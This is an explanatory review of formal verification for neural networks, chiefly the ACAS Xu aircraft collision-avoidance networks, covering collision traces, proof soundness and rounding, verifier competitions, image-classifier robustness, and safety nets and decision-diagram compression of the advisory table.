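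The last encounter may have a more specific cause. The ownship turns left for 86 seconds, and the intruder gradually moves round behind it. Between steps 141 and 142, the direction to the intruder changes by only 1.3 degrees, from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, because −180 and 180 are the same direction, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collide 16 seconds later.

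Bak and Tran call the jump the likely cause. The timing supports this, but they do not test it, for example by continuing the left turn from step 142. The same jump occurs in the other three encounters when the intruder's direction crosses the boundary, but the advisory does not change at that moment. HorizontalCAS avoids the jump for the intruder's direction because its verified networks take x and y positions as inputs.

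### Where the rounded system is safe

In three of the four encounters, the ownship flies at less than 150 feet per second. Bak and Tran suspected that a faster aircraft could get out of the way, so they limited the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They rounded positions to multiples of 250 feet and speeds to multiples of 50 feet per second. The search then found no path to a collision in any of 3.7 million cases. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

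The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and finer rounding led to the third encounter in the table, where the ownship's speed is 964 feet per second. Limiting the intruder to low speeds also failed, as the last encounter shows.

They also tried the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS. The rounded ACAS Xu system was safe in all 38,400 cases. The proof took 60.6 seconds and used at most about two hours of processor time. The HorizontalCAS proof used 227 hours, but it covered networks with unrounded inputs.

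### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran then tested how well random simulation would have found the collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude and another 100 with converging altitudes, all under the same ideal assumptions. The same-altitude batches averaged about 17 collisions each, but the batches with converging altitudes averaged 0.07, so a single batch of these would usually find none.

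Most of the collisions at the same altitude involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the figures are clear.) In 150 million random runs, no collision at the same altitude involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 390. The fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 452 feet per second, compared with 882 in a collision found by the search. Random testing showed that the system was unsafe but understated the range of speeds at which collisions can happen.

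*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turns the same problem into eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The easier ones fix most of the starting values, and the hardest varies the positions, speeds and relative heading together. In a million random runs of the hardest benchmark with both aircraft at the same altitude, about 8 ended in a collision, similar to Bak and Tran's rate of about 11 per million. When the intruder flew a constant turn instead of a straight line, the number of collisions rose to between 411 and 599. Assuming that the intruder flies straight therefore leaves out most of the collision risk, even if the intruder never deliberately chases the ownship.

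Sheikhi and Bak considered full verification of the hardest benchmark beyond the tools of 2023. Random runs of it have already ended in collisions, so the prototype cannot be proved safe throughout the benchmark's range, and the remaining task is to determine exactly where it is safe. Much of the field still studies single advisories, and the ACAS Xu test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses only the ten open-loop properties.

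### Proofs without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reduce the closed-loop problem to a question about one run of a network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. In simplified form, the statement to prove is

start → [(network; motion)*] no collision

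The star stands for any number of repetitions, so the statement means that if an encounter starts in a permitted state, no collision occurs, however many times the advice and motion repeat.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that rules out a collision and still holds after each repetition. Earlier researchers had found one for vertical collision avoidance and worked out which advisories preserve it in each state. The network is safe if it always gives one of those advisories when the invariant holds, and a verifier can check this without simulating any encounters. Network verifiers usually accept only linear conditions, but height under acceleration depends on the square of time. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace the curves with straight pieces, then check any apparent counterexamples against the exact curves.

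They applied the method to networks for climbs and descents, which have 270 ReLUs and nine advisories. The intruder flew level, and the collision was 6 to 40 seconds away. The networks were safe in two of the eight cases for the previous advisory, "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six cases had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one counterexample, a network's advisory to climb was reversed, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The analysis leaves out COC advisories. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even in the two cases that were safe with a level intruder.

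Julian and Kochenderfer had proved their own vertical networks safe. This doesn't conflict with the results of Teuber and colleagues, because those networks were smaller and their forward method considers only situations that can arise from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues consider every state that satisfies the invariant, including some that the network's earlier advice may never lead to. No comparable proof appears to exist for the horizontal ACAS Xu networks.

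### How much do the collisions matter?

Some of the speeds are unusual. A small drone could plausibly fly at 114 feet per second, or 68 knots. But 1,100 feet per second is about 650 knots, which is close to the speed of sound at sea level and above it where airliners cruise. The proof for fast ownships covers speeds of about 590 to 710 knots, which few unmanned aircraft reach, so it offers little practical reassurance. The last collision in the table is more realistic, with an ownship at 66 knots and an intruder at 231. All of these speeds are within the range the designers trained the networks for.

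Bak and Tran do not run the original table on these encounters, so it is unclear whether it would have caused the same collisions. Running it would show whether the network copied the table badly or the table itself gives bad advice. The table could plausibly be at fault, because it was designed to minimise expected cost for intruders that may turn, which can produce poor advice for one that never does. Teuber and colleagues also report that earlier work had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

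The simulated system also differs from the complete ACAS Xu. It uses the networks' raw scores, without the online costs that discourage a weak turn after a strong one, and the first two encounters in the table contain such changes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS Xu can also issue vertical advisories. A climb or descent might have prevented some of the collisions. However, real encounters can be harder than the simulated ones, because real sensors are imperfect and real intruders turn. The traces are strong evidence against the prototype horizontal networks on their own, but weaker evidence about the complete system.

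The more general disagreement is about how to measure safety. Regulators and designers usually compare the rate of near mid-air collisions with and without a system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that, by this measure, TCAS reduces the risk about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. But this measure combines the collisions a system fails to prevent with those it causes. Suppose that 1,000 encounters would end in collisions without a system. One system fails to prevent 125 of them and causes no new ones. Another fails to prevent only 25 but causes 100 collisions in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. Both systems leave 125 collisions, so the measure rates them as equally safe.

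Bak and Tran cite the tail chase as an example of what the average does not show. But requiring that no collision be possible would be too strict, because no system can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that pursues it. A proof also gives the same weight to a one-in-a-billion event as to a common one, which is why Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume much more predictable flying than the table's designers did. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the average but report induced collisions separately, and to require proofs for encounters in which flying straight on would have been safe.

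These studies do not provide the data needed to check even a limit on average risk. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One counterexample does not show that a system breaks this rule, because the probability depends on how often aircraft meet in that way. Bak and Tran chose speeds and directions for their random tests evenly across the whole range, regardless of how often they occur in real traffic.

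## Can the proofs be trusted, and do they extend to image recognition?

A verifier treats the network as an exact formula, but an aircraft would run it on a processor that rounds numbers. The verifier is also a complicated program that may round numbers and contain bugs. A proved property may therefore not hold for the network in use, even if the verification method is sound.

### Rounding errors

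Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing, and the order of a sum affects the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so two correct implementations of a network can give slightly different scores for the same input. If the two best scores are almost equal, the implementations may choose different advisories.

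Most verifiers also use floating point, the rounded arithmetic that processors handle directly. Katz and colleagues chose it for Reluplex because a run can take millions of pivots, and arithmetic with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex avoids dividing by very small numbers and regularly puts its current values back into the original equations to measure the accumulated error. If the error is too large, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one. Katz and colleagues say these safeguards increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

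Two later papers demonstrated this gap. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched near the edge of the region that a complete verifier had declared safe for a trained image classifier, and found images inside it that the running network mislabelled. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, deliberately designed networks with behaviour that an attacker could trigger but a verifier would miss. Very large weights hid this behaviour by making a number vanish from the verifier's arithmetic, like the 1 in the sum above.

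Nobody has suggested that the ACAS Xu networks contain a trap of that kind, so near-ties are the more relevant risk. A verifier can guard against them by proving that the best score leads by a sufficient margin. If the lead is more than 2e throughout a region, every implementation whose rounding changes each score by at most e gives the same advisory there. The verifier must also control its own rounding, for example by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim that their verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor, and it uses a graphics processor for large networks.

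Rounding also complicates the annual verification competition. Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample just outside the property's input region, and both answers could count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* now requires the input to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with fixed software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. The organisers acknowledge that their own run is rounded too, so some borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

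### Planted counterexamples

Bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding. A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. In the competition, a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every question in a set about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

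In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on networks with errors planted in known places. They generated small random inputs and trained each network to give the wrong label, by a narrow margin, at ten chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked each region from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, ran a second set of attacks, and discarded every planted error the attacks exposed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks they examined closely, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly labelled one was less than 0.001, on inputs that ranged from −1 to 1.

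α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, each falsely proved all ten properties with hidden counterexamples in two networks that average neighbouring values. Both tools calculate bounds with the same software library, which assumed that the averaging windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have since fixed the library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 counterexamples in three other networks, and the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

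No tool gave a false proof for any of the 137 counterexamples in ordinary ReLU networks without averaging, the kind most like the ACAS Xu networks. This is reassuring, but the tools had only 100 seconds per question and often reached no answer. On the simplest convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole input, the best tool proved fewer than half of the properties that had no planted counterexample.

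The competition now includes tests of this kind. One turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and four tools answered all 100 correctly in 2026. Another has 60 questions based on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly, and its answer to the remaining question was the only one it was penalised for among the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition.

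### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Take the small network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. A certificate splits the question into two cases. If the first ReLU is on and the second is off, the equations are

y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 and f₁ − x = 0, with f₂ = 0.

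Adding the two equations gives y − f₂ − x = 0. For a forbidden output, y is at least 1.5, and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5 and cannot be 0. The case with the second ReLU on leads to the same contradiction. The certificate consists of the split and, for each case, the multiples of the equations to add. A checker adds them, substitutes the limits and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the split or the multiples.

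Certificates for real networks are very large because the verifier also records every tighter limit it derives, and each one needs its own proof. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shrink them in two ways. Their program works backwards from each contradiction and deletes any limit that was not used to reach it. It then deletes limits that were used but not needed. In the small example, if the verifier had derived x ≤ 0.9, the left side would be at least 0.6. With the original limit of 1, the left side is still at least 0.5, which is enough for a contradiction, so the derived limit can be deleted.

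They tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, making 180 questions, and allowed five hours and 16 GB of memory for each. On the 82 proofs that every version completed, the average certificate shrank from about 302,000 steps to 53,000, or by 82%. The average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, while verification took 11% longer. Smaller certificates also used less memory. The original version finished 123 questions and ran out of memory on the other 57. When only the unused limits were deleted, the verifier finished 151 and ran out of time on the other 29.

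The best competition tools settle all 180 of these cases in under two minutes each, but without certificates, so verification with checkable proofs is still much slower. Isac and colleagues also timed the checker built into Marabou, and a separately written one would give stronger assurance. Even a perfect certificate is a proof about the exact formula, so it doesn't cover rounding in the network on the aircraft. The competition's organisers describe certificates as a longer-term goal and do not yet require them.

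### From days to seconds

The 2017 runs on the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions, and three tools answered all of them. The table shows ten of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
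| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 |

The first 45 questions all ended in proofs, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each. The order of the questions suggests that they cover property 1 on each of the 45 networks. If so, the property also holds on the four networks where Reluplex ran out of time in the 2017 study. The next nine questions would then cover property 2 on the networks which that study left out, those with COC as the previous advisory. At least five of these nine ended in violations.

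Tools are penalised for wrong answers and for answers that lack a valid counterexample, and the published totals do not separate the two. Agate had 46 penalties and no confirmed violations, which fits its developer's explanation that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. A correct answer earns 10 points and a penalised one loses 150, so one penalty cancels out 15 correct answers.

The points do not show whether a tool has proved anything. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near them for the most extreme outputs, and declares a property proved if none of those outputs violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". For each of 115 such answers on ACAS Xu, it still received full points, as a tool with a real proof would.

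α,β-CROWN has won both recent competitions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among the seven tools that finished. In 2026, Vibecheck took second place, ahead of PyRAT. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it had no penalised answers in the main part of the competition.

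Better methods account for only part of the speed. Many tools now use graphics processors, and developers can tune their tools to the ACAS Xu networks and properties, which have been public for years. The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. One set of 2026 questions includes altered copies of older test networks, some of them from ACAS Xu. The copies compute exactly the same outputs as the originals, but more of their ReLUs can switch within the region. PyRAT answered only 78% of that set, even though the altered versions had three times the time limit, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all of it.

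### How large an image network can a verifier handle?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, with a time limit averaging 20 minutes per property. The properties covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. The published description does not give the size of the changes, and 18 properties are too few to show how robust the network is in general.

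Results for smaller networks give a better idea of what the proofs require, because α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to make proofs easier. The table shows three of these networks. A change of 1/255 is one brightness step, and the last column gives the number of images for which the verifier proved that no allowed change leads to a wrong label.

| Images | Allowed change per input | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct |
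|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 kinds in images of 64 by 64. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 attempts, so more time could raise the proven share only slightly. The main obstacle is that these networks are not very accurate or robust, and training them to withstand larger changes makes them even less accurate.

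Results were worse for road signs. The competition's three sign classifiers use weights of only +1 or −1 in most layers, to save memory and energy. The most accurate of them labelled 96% of German test signs correctly. The 45 verification problems allowed image changes of between 1 and 15, apparently measured in brightness steps. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the problems, and no tool proved that any of the 45 was free of violations.

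Verification also extends to simple object detectors. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a much reduced version of YOLO, a well-known detector, on 52-by-52-pixel pictures. Each property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep marking the same object when the picture changes slightly. The properties don't rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake for no reason.

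False proofs remain a concern for the more complicated image networks. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 of the 2026 vision transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT finished tenth overall and had ten penalised answers on other questions. The organisers gave its vision transformer proofs full points because no tool produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find one. This closely resembles Marabou's case in 2023. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition provides no way to confirm them.

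### What a region of similar images leaves out

Most of these properties cover one photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a few brightness steps per pixel. Common changes are much larger. If a camera turns enough to shift the picture by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white sign may go from nearly black to nearly white, a change of more than 200 steps. Fog can lighten dark areas by dozens of steps. A region that allows eight steps therefore excludes the same street a moment later or in fog, a bus on its side, and a pedestrian who appears in none of the test photographs.

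Enlarging the region doesn't help much, because the pixels may then change independently and erase the object, so the correct label would no longer be the same throughout the region. Fog and camera movement change many pixels together in a regular pattern, which separate limits on each pixel don't capture.

One set of competition questions, MetaRoom, shows how restrictive this is. It tests whether a classifier keeps its label when a camera in a room moves or turns slightly. The designers calculate the darkest and brightest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and let the pixels vary freely between these limits. This region contains every real view along the path, but also many images that no camera position could produce. The movements have to be extremely small, around 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of these 100 properties and found violations in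 six.

A car could in principle run a verifier on each new frame instead of relying on old photographs. But it would need an answer many times a second, and nobody would have labelled the frame. Without that label, the verifier could prove only that small changes to the frame don't change the network's classification, and it could prove this even if the classification were wrong by a wide margin.

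A stronger property would require the network to detect a pedestrian whenever an image contains one. But a pedestrian has no exact definition in terms of pixels, and people disagree about some cases, such as a reflection in a window, a child in a pushchair or a leg visible behind a van. A person and a realistic poster of a person may produce identical pixels, so the pixels alone do not always determine the right answer. The ACAS Xu properties avoid this difficulty because the inputs are themselves distances, angles and speeds.

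### Replacing the camera with a generator

One way around the problem is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to TaxiNet, the task of steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the camera image for a given position and heading. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives one larger network:

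(position, heading, appearance) → generator → image → controller → steering

The verifier now handles a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. It can also combine the network with the aircraft's motion, as in the closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu. The researchers used this approach to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centreline.

The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images of a wet runway or a low sun, the proof does not apply to those conditions. The researchers therefore also measured how well the generated images covered the real ones, but that measurement relies on a sample of images and is not a proof.

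The competition uses the same combined network in 60 questions. The network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools answered every question, with 59 proofs and one violation. Each question is whether the steering output stays close to a simpler linear model, so the answers do not by themselves show that the aircraft is safe.

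A similar set of properties concerns the distance from a car to the vehicle ahead. The generator draws the vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires the two distances to agree within a small margin. The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and found violations of 12. A violation may mean that the second network misjudged the distance in an accurate picture, or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance, and the verifier's result does not show which.

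The competition's distribution-shift questions use handwritten digits. The generator takes a digit and a description of how to distort it, here by slanting it, and a classifier labels the result. The region covers a range of distortions around a typical one. Six tools answered all 72 questions, proving 64 and finding violations in the other eight. The method could in principle cover fog or snow, but only if the designers know of the change in advance and have enough examples to train a generator. It also assumes that every distorted image still shows the original digit.

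Xu and colleagues face a related difficulty in verifying only the last layers of a digit classifier. When the verifier finds a counterexample among the features, their program tries to solve for an image that would produce it. If the equations have no solution, no such image exists, so the program discards the counterexample.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach accepts a small chance of error in return for a guarantee on networks of almost any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and use the most common label. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, no change to the image smaller than

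R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below a given number, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

The formula holds because moving the image by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Many copies remain in the region with the original label. In the worst possible arrangement of labels, the probability of the winning label falls from p to

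Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimate a lower limit from samples. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, they accept a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high, which would make the guarantee unjustified. The method never examines the network's weights, so the number of ReLUs does not matter. On ImageNet, it guaranteed the correct label for 49% of test images against any change smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture alters each input by only about a third of a brightness step, but an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

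The guarantee applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the original network's answer. A car would therefore have to run the network many times for every frame, and the network must work well on noisy pictures. More noise increases the guaranteed distance but hides details the network needs. Like the pixel limits, the guarantee covers only changes around a given photograph, so it has the same difficulty with fog, pose and new objects.

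For networks too large for its exact analysis, NNV uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method tests a sample of inputs and uses the results to set limits on the network's outputs that should hold for a chosen share of new inputs. This assumes that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, which is no longer true when, for example, a car drives from clear weather into fog.

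## How can a system be made safe when its network makes errors?

Verification can locate some of a network's errors, but the designer must still deal with them. For ACAS Xu, the designer can store the correct advisories for the places where the network is wrong, compress the advisory table without using a network, or change the network's weights. The system can also monitor the network in flight and hand over to a simpler controller. The methods that rely on the table give the strongest guarantees, but a system that reads camera images has no such table.

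### Safety nets

A safety net is a small table of correct advisories for encounters that the network gets wrong. The computer consults it first, and runs the network only if the current encounter is not in it. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* builds one as follows:

1. The grid values of the original table divide the input space into boxes. With three inputs, each box has eight corners, and every corner is a state in the table.
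2. For each box, the computer lists the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. A verifier determines which advisories the network can give anywhere inside the box. The box passes if all of them are on the list from the corners.
4. Every box that fails goes into the safety net, with the matching part of the original table.

For example, if all eight corners of a box give strong left, the box passes only if the network gives strong left throughout. If some corners give strong left and others give clear of conflict (COC), the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box.

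For aircraft that have already lost vertical separation (τ = 0), the table has about 36.8 million boxes. The researchers fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a verifier that quickly calculates outer bounds, settled about 78% of these in 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact solver took 48 to 63 hours for the rest.

| Network design | Parameters per network | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes |
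|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the prototype | 13,305 | 24,057 | 7.9% |
| Slightly larger, layers of equal width | 15,855 | 6,912 | 2.3% |
| Layers that narrow towards the output | 28,229 | 1,664 | 0.5% |

The 1,664 failed boxes take up only 39 kB. The paper gives a total of 217.8 MB for that design, nearly all of it for the networks, but that is about 171 bytes per parameter. At the usual four bytes, the networks would need about 5 MB.

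These figures cover one pair of speeds. The researchers chose it as a worst case, reasoning that slower aircraft mostly get similar advisories. This assumption is risky for the prototype because most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship. If the same share of boxes failed at every pair of speeds, the safety net would have 121 times as many boxes. Storing the limits of a box's five inputs takes 40 bytes, so the safety net would need between 8 and 116 MB for τ = 0 alone.

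### Agreement over boxes and at points

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and its companion for climbs and descents, which they call HCAS and VCAS. They ran each network at every grid point and stored every point where its advisory differed from the table's:

| System | Grid points | Network agrees with the table | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
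| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(One MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.) Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need. On that basis, the size falls by a factor of about 860 for HCAS and 18 for VCAS.

HCAS and VCAS have far smaller tables than ACAS X, partly because they simplify the problem. HCAS, for instance, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the correct advisories, with one byte per grid point in a fixed order, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets, so the study does not show that a safety net saves memory on these two systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS list to about 20 MiB. They warn against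 using their sizes to predict those of a full ACAS X, which would need a considerably larger safety net.

In this design, a poor network is as safe as a good one, because the stored corrections cover all its mistakes at the grid points, but it needs more memory. The best networks in the study had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes. Training them to output only the best advisory, instead of reproducing every score, reduced the typical number of mistakes at least tenfold.

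Checking points takes much less computation than checking boxes, but it does not test the network between the points. Suppose the table gives strong left at 1,000 and 2,000 feet. A network that gives strong left at both distances but COC from 1,400 to 1,600 feet passes the point check. A verifier that examined the whole box would find the COC advisory, and the box would go into the safety net.

Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding every encounter to the nearest grid point before consulting the safety net or the network, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked. The rounding is coarse at long range. Neighbouring distances in the HCAS grid are up to 8,000 feet apart, so the rounded distance can be wrong by up to 4,000 feet. Angles are 9 degrees apart, and rounding by half a step shifts the calculated position of an intruder 40,000 feet away about 3,100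 feet sideways. Christensen and colleagues say that the original tables interpolate between grid points, which would make these errors smaller, but Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point.

Checking boxes can also miss errors. Suppose that the table gives strong left at 4,000 feet, COC at 5,000 and strong left again at 6,000. The boxes on either side of 5,000 feet both allow COC and strong left, so a network that gives strong left throughout passes, although it is wrong at 5,000 feet. This seems to matter in practice, because the network with narrowing layers disagreed with the table at about 4% of all states, but only 0.5% of the boxes failed. *Towards Certification* claims that the combined system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, which is therefore too strong where an advisory covers only a thin slice of the grid.

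With either kind of check, the guarantee is agreement with the table, including the table's own mistakes.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues store the table's advisories without a network, using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram answers a yes-or-no question through a series of tests on variables that are each 0 or 1. Take three variables, and suppose the answer is yes if x and y are both 1, or if y and z are both 1:

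f(x, y, z) = (x and y) or (y and z)

A full decision tree that tests x, then y, then z has one test of x, two of y and four of z, seven in all. A decision diagram removes the tests that make no difference and merges identical parts. If x is 1, the answer is y, so there is no need to test z. If x is 0, the answer is yes only if y and z are both 1. This leaves four tests: one of x, two different tests of y and one of z.

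Testing y first is better still. If y is 0, the answer is no. If y is 1, the diagram tests x. The answer is yes if x is 1, and otherwise depends on z. This diagram has only three tests, and it gives the same answer as the full tree for all eight combinations.

An ACAS Xu state needs 30 such variables: six each for the distance and the two angles, and four each for the two speeds and τ. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values with a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one binary digit. Ordinary binary changes three digits between 3 and 4 (011 to 100), but the Gray code changes one (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so the Gray code makes parts of the diagram easier to merge. For the table with strong right as the previous advisory, choosing a better order of tests reduced the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

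The five 944 MB tables became five compiled programs of 1.8 to 2.8 MB each. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out the costs, which take up ten bytes per state. An advisory fits in one byte, so a plain list of advisories would take about 90 MB per table. The compiled diagrams are 32 to 50 times smaller than such a list. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated code against every entry in the tables and found no differences.

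The diagrams are also fast, because finding an advisory takes at most about 130 simple tests, compared with about 13,000 multiplications for a network. The times below are in microseconds:

| Device | Network, average | Network, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.5 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
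| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |

The longest times for the diagrams probably come from interruptions by the operating system. On a programmable chip with no operating system, the longest time was 2.2 microseconds. The network's times are less trustworthy, because its shortest time on the desktop, 0.009 microseconds, is too short for 13,000 multiplications. In any case, even the slowest board could run a network 300 times in about 0.15 seconds on average, well within the one second between advisories.

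### What the exact table says about the ten properties

Since a diagram matches its table exactly, a computer can use it to check a property of the table itself. The computer builds a second diagram for the states the property covers and a third for the permitted advisories, then looks for a covered state whose advisory is not permitted. If there is none, the property holds at every grid point.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties of Katz and colleagues in this way. Properties 5 to 10 all hold in the table for the previous advisory on which Katz and colleagues tested each one. Property 5 fails for two other previous advisories and property 7 for two others, but the 2017 study did not check the networks for those. Boniol and colleagues go further than these results support when they report that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables. They ask whether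 the table or the property should then count as the truth.

The remaining property is property 1, which Katz and colleagues proved on 41 networks but which fails in three of the five tables. Property 1 limits the score of COC, and property 2 concerns how that score ranks. The diagrams contain no scores, so Boniol and colleagues must have reworded both properties, but they don't give the new wording. Both properties show the same pattern of results across the five tables, as we would expect if the rewording made them the same statement about the advisory.

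The check is more informative about the networks' known faults. Property 8 holds in the table, so N2,9 is also wrong by the current standard when it violates that property. The same applies to N1,9 and property 7. Properties 3 and 4 hold in all five tables, apparently for every τ, although three networks violate them when vertical separation will not be lost for at least 60 seconds. COC seemed reasonable in those cases, but the tables apparently do not advise it. However, a property also holds if no grid point lies in its region, and Boniol and colleagues do not report how many points each region contains.

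### Is a network still necessary?

The network was originally meant to save memory. The diagrams need only about 12 MB and make no errors at the grid points, so that reason no longer applies when there is one intruder in a known position.

However, when there are several intruders or the sensors are uncertain, ACAS Xu combines the costs of all five advisories across intruders or possible states, and the diagrams do not contain those costs. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for several intruders and estimate that including the costs would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger.

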